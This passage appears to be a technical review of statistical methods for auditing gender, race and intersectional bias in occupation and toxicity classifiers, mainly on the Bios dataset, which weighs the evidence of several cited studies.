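A permutation test checks whether a gap between genders is larger than chance would produce, without assuming a particular distribution for the noise. Suppose an auditor has recorded whether the classifier labelled each surgeon correctly. The auditor randomly shuffles the genders among the surgeons, recalculates the gap in accuracy between men and women, and repeats this thousands of times. If gender makes no difference to whether the classifier recognises a surgeon, the real gap should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

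For many measures, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, also divide each result by its estimated standard error. They do this because shuffling assumes that the two groups are alike in every respect. If women and men have the same average predicted probability but a different spread, the difference in spread can make an unadjusted test indicate a gap in the average. The problem doesn't arise for a TPR gap in one occupation, because each prediction is either right or wrong, so two groups with the same rate also have the same spread.

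To test a mitigation, the auditor can toss a coin for each surgeon to decide whether to swap the predictions made with and without it. If the mitigation has no systematic effect, the change in the gap should be about as large after swapping as before.

Running this test for every occupation makes false alarms likely. With 28 tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the expected number of false alarms is 1.4, and the chance of at least one is 76%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less (*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2024). For 28 occupations, each p-value has to be below 0.0018. The surgeon gap on the full test set would then have to exceed about 7.5 points instead of 4.7.

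The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged occupations. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{28}\times 0.05$$

and flags that occupation and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would flag four occupations. Bonferroni flags one and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

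*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of flags that are false in large samples when the groups don't overlap, which is the case on Bios because each person has one occupation. If there are no real gaps, every flag is false, so the procedure limits the chance of flagging anything, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice for an auditor who will investigate each flagged occupation further, since missing a real gap is usually worse than checking a false alarm.

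In large occupations, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. With around 13,000 female professors in the test set, this can happen with a gap of one point. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore includes tests of whether a disparity exceeds a preset tolerance, rather than whether it differs from zero.

Even a count of occupations should be compared with chance. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, three of the four methods each widened the gap in 11 of the 28 occupations. A method that only shuffled the gaps at random would widen about 14, and a result at least as far from 14 as 11 would occur about a third of the time. INLP widened only 4, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so its improvement was broad. The equal-opportunity method cut the RMS gap by about as much, but its count of 11 is hard to distinguish from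 chance. These probabilities treat the occupations as independent, which isn't quite true because they compete for the same people.

### When the test counts the wrong thing

A p-value can be tiny because the same people were counted many times. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six embedding models of the kind recruitment systems use to match CVs with jobs. The models encode each text as a vector, and the system matches texts whose vectors point in similar directions. For each occupation in Bios, Yadav calculated the average similarity between women's and men's biographies and interpreted a lower average as more gender bias.

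The first analysis compared two models using every pair of a woman and a man in the same occupation, up to 290 million pairs. It gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference in similarity of 0.0046. But the pairs came from only thousands of people, and each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so they provided far less evidence than 290 million independent pairs would.

Yadav replaced this with a paired test that uses one score per occupation. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the 28 differences between two models by size, then compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. Fine-tuning a model to classify document pairs as relevant or irrelevant lowered the similarity from 0.776 to 0.764 ($p=0.218$). Fine-tuning by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate a teacher model's output, lowered it to 0.599, and the similarity fell for all 28 occupations.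 The p-value was 0.0000000075, the lowest this test can give with 28 occupations.

Chance can't explain that result, but it may not mean that bias increased. When Yadav shifted all the vectors so that their average was zero, or removed their main shared directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. Distillation may have spread all the biographies further apart, which would lower the similarity between two women's biographies as well as between a woman's and a man's. Comparing the two kinds of pairs would help settle this.

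Yadav's other evidence comes from StereoSet, which tests whether a model places a sentence closer to a stereotypical ending than to an anti-stereotypical one. Both distilled models favoured stereotypes about professions, with p-values of 0.0004 and 0.016. Yadav ran 24 such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only the first of these two results would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.002. The paper's headline claim that distillation increases bias is therefore stronger than its evidence. As Yadav notes, the audit measures similarity between texts, not which candidates a recruiter would see.

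Auditors of commercial models face a different limit, because they often have to pay for every prediction. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that tries to measure a gap with fewer queries. BAFA first uses the commercial model to score a small, representative set of biographies. It then trains two BERT models that approximately reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gender gap and the other with the smallest. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA next queries the commercial model on the biographies where the two BERT models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow.

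BAFA was tested on Bios with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The test measured the gap in AUC, the probability that the model gives a surgeon a higher score than someone who isn't a surgeon. BAFA needed about 340 queries to bring its average error below 0.02, while random sampling within groups needed 1,748.

BAFA does save queries, but an error of 0.02 is large here because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. At the looser target of 0.05, an auditor could guess a gap of zero without making any queries and still meet the target. BAFA's ranges are also unreliable on this dataset, where they contained the true gap in only 33% to 37% of checks, compared with at least 95% on a dataset of online comments. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini, and warn against treating the ranges as guarantees.

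Choosing queries well also can't make up for having too few biographies. BAFA estimates the gap in a fixed pool of about 50,000 biographies, which is itself a sample. To measure a surgeon TPR gap like the one from 2019 to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 4,400 female surgeons and as many male surgeons. Bios contains fewer than half that many female surgeons.

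## Do the findings hold for other identities and languages?

Almost all the evidence on occupation classifiers concerns women and men in English biographies. Bios has no labels for race, nationality or sexuality, so researchers who study these identities have to use other datasets or infer identity from clues such as names.

### Race and dialect

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP, which erases an attribute by removing the directions that predict it, on race as well as gender. They trained a classifier to tell happy tweets from sad ones, using emojis as the labels. Half of the tweets were happy, and half were in African American English (AAE), with the rest in Standard American English. They varied only how the two dialects were divided between happy and sad tweets. For example, when 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE, 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

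| AAE share of happy tweets | Factor by which AAE multiplies the odds of "happy" | Accuracy, before → after erasure | TPR gap (points), before → after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 |
| 80% | 4 | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 |

Since nothing else changed, the imbalance must have caused the rise from 19 points to 45. The correlation between the gap and gender share on Bios can't prove this, because nurses and surgeons differ in much more than their gender balance. Researchers can resample Bios to change that balance, but the number of people in the dataset limits how far they can go. With 1,735 male nurses, a training set in which 80% of the nurses are men can contain at most about 2,170 nurses without repeating anyone.

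The 19-point gap existed even when the dialects were evenly split, so imbalance doesn't explain it. It may come from the encoder, DeepMoji, which learned to predict emojis from millions of tweets, or from differences in how well emojis reflect the mood of tweets in each dialect.

Erasure removed two thirds of the largest gap, but the classifier was then right only 67% of the time. A classifier that ignored dialect should be right about 76% of the time, as it was when dialect gave no clue to the answer, so INLP must have removed information about mood along with dialect.

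The groups in this experiment are dialects, which are only a rough stand-in for race. A Black person who tweets in Standard American English is counted in the other group.

Romanov and colleagues inferred race in Bios from names. They used data on how often people with a given first name or surname are white to estimate each person's probability of being white, then assigned the label "white" or "non-white" at random using that probability. Some labels are therefore wrong, which makes a real gap look smaller. If 20% of the people labelled non-white are white and 10% of those labelled white are non-white, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7, as long as the labelling errors are unrelated to the biographies.

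"Non-white" also combines groups that a classifier may treat differently. When the researchers sorted the names into 12 clusters by their word vectors, one cluster contained mostly Asian names. A gap in favor of Asian surgeons could hide a gap against Black surgeons in the combined results.

Their name-based penalty reduced the race gap on Bios, and they also tested it on a census dataset that records people's race. The stronger version of the penalty lowered the RMS race gap there from 12.0 points to 8.0 and the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3, while the average TPR fell by only half a point. However, the dataset had no names, so the researchers invented them from each person's recorded race and gender. This made the test easy, because the invented names were much better clues to race and gender than real ones would be.

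### Identity words and false alarms

In toxicity detection, a classifier decides whether an online comment is abusive. The main worry is that it will flag harmless comments. For example, a platform might remove the comment "I am a gay man" because its classifier associates "gay" with abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) showed that imbalances in the training data can cause this bias.

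The word "gay" pushes a toxicity classifier towards wrongly labelling a comment "toxic", much as "she" pushes a Bios classifier towards the wrong label "nurse". The occupation word is removed from the Bios classifier's input, but an identity word has to stay in a comment because a moderator often can't recognise an insult aimed at gay people without it. Bios also compares women with men, while a toxicity test compares comments that mention gay people with other comments, regardless of who wrote them.

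Steed and colleagues tested whether bias from pre-training carries over to this task as well. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and measured false alarms for 50 terms for gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and religion. According to the text, their measure is the false positive rate for comments with a given term, divided by the rate for all comments. But the printed formula divides false negative rates instead, which are the shares of toxic comments that the classifier *misses*. Let $i$ be the identity term, and let $T=1$ mean that a human judged the comment toxic and $\hat{T}=1$ that the classifier did. A false-alarm ratio would then be

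$$\frac{P(\hat{T}=1\mid I=i,\ T=0)}{P(\hat{T}=1\mid T=0)}$$

The printed version has every 0 and 1 the other way round. It would be correct if 1 meant "non-toxic", so the researchers may have described their labels the wrong way round. They report that the classifier labels the single word "gay" as toxic, which fits the false-alarm reading.

Replacing the pre-trained weights with random ones, or adding noise to the word embeddings, lowered the median bias modestly. The largest biases, including the one against "gay", did not fall and in some cases grew. The drop in median bias may also be partly an artefact, because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% with random weights, and a classifier that raises many false alarms overall will have lower ratios. If it wrongly flags 5% of all harmless comments, the ratio for one term can be as high as 20, but if it flags 30%, the ratio can't exceed 3.3.

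A second experiment gives clearer evidence about pre-training. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. Without pre-training, the new pattern of bias had almost no correlation with the original one (0.09), but with pre-training the correlation was still 0.93. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult.

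Pre-training therefore seems to matter more for toxicity than for occupations. In the regressions, the predicted false-alarm ratio was about 4% higher when the pre-trained model's completions of sentences about a group were more negative by a typical amount. On Bios, the corresponding effect was tiny and in the opposite direction to the one expected. The fine-tuning data still mattered for toxicity. When the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was ten percentage points higher, the predicted ratio was about 6% higher.

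A false positive rate also depends on the score at which the platform removes a comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares the whole distribution of scores for each group, and provides a large test set of real comments labelled for the identities they mention.

### Combined identities

A classifier can look fair for each attribute separately and still be unfair to people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose its true positive rate (TPR) is 60% for both women from rich countries and men from poorer ones, and 80% for both women from poorer countries and men from rich ones. If the four groups are the same size, the TPR is 70% for women, men, people from rich countries and people from poorer ones. Researchers call this problem *fairness gerrymandering*.

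Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, tested for intersectional bias by adding a second attribute to Bios: whether the person's country is wealthy. They inferred the country from the places and institutions in each biography's first sentence and classified its wealth using World Bank data. A manual check of more than 200 biographies found the labels 93% accurate. They kept only nurses and surgeons and trained a small network on BERT's CLS vectors.

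They compared INLP with a method that adds constraints to training. For every group $g$, it tries to keep

$$\gamma_g\,|\text{TPR}_g-\text{TPR}|\le\nu$$

where TPR without a subscript is the rate for everyone, $\nu$ is the permitted deviation and $\gamma_g$ can make the limit stricter for under-represented groups. The researchers applied each method to the two attributes separately, to the four combinations, or to all eight of these groups. The table shows results when they allowed performance to fall by up to 5%. The F-score combines precision and TPR, and the deviations cover all eight groups.

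| Method | F-score | Average deviation (points) | Largest deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| INLP, separate attributes | 0.949 | 8.7 | 29.1 |
| INLP, all eight groups | 0.917 | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Constraints, separate attributes | 0.953 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
| Constraints, four combinations | 0.949 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| Constraints, all eight groups | 0.951 | 4.9 | 17.0 |

On Bios, constraining gender and wealth separately worked best, even for the worst-served group. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) nonetheless summarises the study as showing that methods based on separate attributes are prone to gerrymandering. That summary better fits the study's other task, hate speech detection, where constraints on every group cut the largest deviation to 13.5 points, against 23.0 for constraints on separate attributes.

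But the Bios figures for the worst-served group may be based on very few people. About 97.5% of the nurses came from wealthy countries and 87% were women. If the test set of 5,400 had the usual ratio of nurses to surgeons, and gender was unrelated to country wealth among nurses, it would contain about ten male nurses from poorer countries. Classifying one more correctly would raise that group's TPR by about ten points, so two or three people could account for the whole difference between some rows of the table.

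TPR estimates quickly become less reliable as researchers add attributes, because each group contains fewer people. Four yes-or-no attributes divide 28 occupations into 448 groups. If 5% of the 493 female surgeons in the full Bios test set belonged to a particular ethnic minority, that group would have about 25 people, and a TPR near 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Splitting the roughly 34 female rappers by race would produce estimates that are close to meaningless.

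### Five attributes of Stack Exchange users

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (June 2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues tested whether one round of erasure can reduce several biases together, without labels for any of them. They predicted whether an answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange would get a good score, and measured TPR gaps by the writer's gender, country, type of display name, reputation and level of activity.

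Their method, H-SAL, extends SAL, which removes the directions in which text vectors vary most closely with an attribute label. H-SAL replaces the label with a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of the author's "About me" text:

$$\Omega=\text{average of }\mathbf{x}\,\mathbf{h}^{\top}\text{ over all answers}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that represents a question and its answer. With a two-valued label, SAL can remove only a couple of directions. H-SAL can find many more because a profile can mention a city, a university and a job, and the researchers removed 50. The table shows the TPR gaps in percentage points for two of the four communities, averaged over BERT and two larger language models.

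| Attribute | Stack Overflow: none / SAL / H-SAL | English: none / SAL / H-SAL |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 / 2.0 / 1.3 | 9.9 / 9.1 / 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Reputation | 8.6 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 9.8 / 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Activity | 7.7 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 3.6 / 6.5 |

H-SAL often matched or beat SAL, usually while lowering accuracy by one to three points. Removing 50 random directions had much less effect on most of the gaps, so H-SAL's advantage doesn't come only from removing more directions. This is encouraging for employers who lack gender or race labels but have text in which people describe themselves.

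The evidence is weakest for gender, the attribute that matters most on Bios. For BERT alone, H-SAL increased the gender gap in three of the four communities. Shao and colleagues inferred gender from display names and could match few of them. The test data for the Super User community had only 188 women and 188 men. If each wrote one answer and half of the answers were good, chance alone would produce a gap of six or seven points, and BERT's gap before erasure was 6.1 points. The classifiers in the gender tests were also only 54% to 59% accurate, when guessing gives 50%.

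The clearest successes were with reputation, which is harder to call a bias. Users earn reputation partly by writing good answers, so a link between reputation and an answer's score is partly justified, whereas a person's gender is not comparable evidence of whether she is a surgeon.

### People who use other pronouns

Bios has no group for people who use pronouns other than "he" and "she", and Steed and colleagues say their results don't cover bias against these people. The researchers did measure the probability their model assigned to "they" and "them", but only as a neutral baseline for the other pronouns. The Winogender sentences include versions with "they", so researchers can at least test coreference systems on that pronoun.

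The scrubbing list from the original Bios study also leaves out "they", "their" and "Mx". Scrubbing would therefore keep the pronouns in a biography of someone who uses "they" while removing them from nearly all the others, which could make that person easier to single out.

Collecting new data would help, but the groups would be small. If one surgeon in 200 used "they" (an invented figure), a test set the size of Bios's would contain about 17 such surgeons, and a TPR near 50% would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. An auditor could pool several occupations, or change "she" to "they" in existing biographies and count how many predictions change. The swap test would have thousands of examples, but it would measure only the effect of the pronoun, not other ways the classifier fails people who use it.

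### Job titles that mark gender

In English, an engineer can delete "she" without changing the job title "author", but in German the title itself indicates gender, since a male author is an *Autor* and a female author is an *Autorin*. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how this affects occupational coding, in which survey researchers assign each person's job to one of 1,286 official categories.

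One study took 39 pairs of masculine and feminine job titles from a German survey and used five embedding models to find the five occupational categories most similar to each title. Between 54% and 82% of the pairs got different suggestions for the two forms, depending on the model and how much of the official category text it compared. For *Autor*, one list included composer and publishing manager, while the list for *Autorin* had editor and notary instead.

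These percentages sound worse than they are, because a pair counts as different if even one of the five suggestions differs. With 1,286 categories, a slight change in a vector can easily swap the fifth suggestion for the sixth. Comparing the results with those for other small changes, such as a synonym or a plural, would show how much of the difference is specific to gender.

It matters more whether the correct category is on the list. OpenAI's model included it for 62% of titles on average and did better with feminine forms, by up to 18 points (72% against 54%). IBM's model did better with masculine forms by 15 points in one set-up. But the 18-point difference is only seven titles out of 39, and it is the largest among 35 combinations of model and category text. Kononykhina and colleagues accept that the smaller differences for the other three models could be noise, and the 18-point difference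 may be noise too. They did not test inclusive forms such as *Lehrer\*in* or neutral ones such as *Lehrkraft* (both for "teacher").

### Bios in other languages

Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, collected biographies in Spanish, French and German with a search pattern like the English one that covered masculine and feminine job titles. They removed names and pronouns and trained classifiers with multilingual BERT, a single encoder pre-trained on many languages. The gaps below are average absolute differences in percentage points.

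| Language | Biographies | Occupations | Men per woman | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397,907 | 28 | 1.2 | 84.4% | 7.3 |
| Spanish | 82,863 | 72 | 2.7 | 67.9% | 4.2 |
| French | 59,490 | 27 | 2.5 | 79.2% | 8.8 |
| German | 12,976 | 27 | 3.5 | 72.7% | 4.9 |

So the gaps aren't unique to English, but the table can't show which language has the fairest classifier. The Spanish classifier had to choose among 72 occupations and was wrong almost a third of the time. The German figure is suspiciously low, because a quarter of the German biographies would include only about 26 women per occupation, and chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 8 points. The reported average probably leaves out small occupations or gives them less weight.

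Scrubbing also removes less gender information in these languages. A Spanish biography without its pronouns may still describe a woman as *licenciada* (a graduate) where a man would be *licenciado*. Spanish writers also often omit "he" and "she", so gender labels based on pronouns may contain more mistakes than English labels.

Small groups are an even bigger problem in other languages than in English. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) kept only occupations with at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men, which left 16 in English, 6 in Spanish and 4 in French. For three Indian languages, *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021) found no suitable biographies in the web archive and used machine translations of English ones. A classifier tested on those translations is still tested on people from the English-language web, and the gendered forms in their biographies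 depend on the translation program.

An engineer might hope to remove gender using plentiful English data and apply the result to other languages. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, found that this doesn't work with INLP. A gender classifier trained on French biographies was right for 98.1% of English ones, so multilingual BERT represents gender similarly in both languages. Erasure hardly transferred at all, as the accuracy of gender prediction shows:

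| Biographies | Always guessing "man" | No erasure | Erasure learned from English | From French | From Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7% | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 71.5% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 72.6% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

This is because a few strong gender directions are similar across the languages, while many weaker ones belong to a single language. One shared direction is enough to predict gender, but erasing gender requires removing all of them. An engineer therefore needs Spanish biographies with gender labels to erase gender from Spanish biographies with INLP. Erasure also reduced the accuracy of occupation prediction more in Spanish, from 57.8% to 51.8%, than in English, where it fell from 79.9% to 78.1%. Gonen and colleagues did not measure TPR gaps, so it is unknown whether erasure would have benefited Spanish-speaking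 women.
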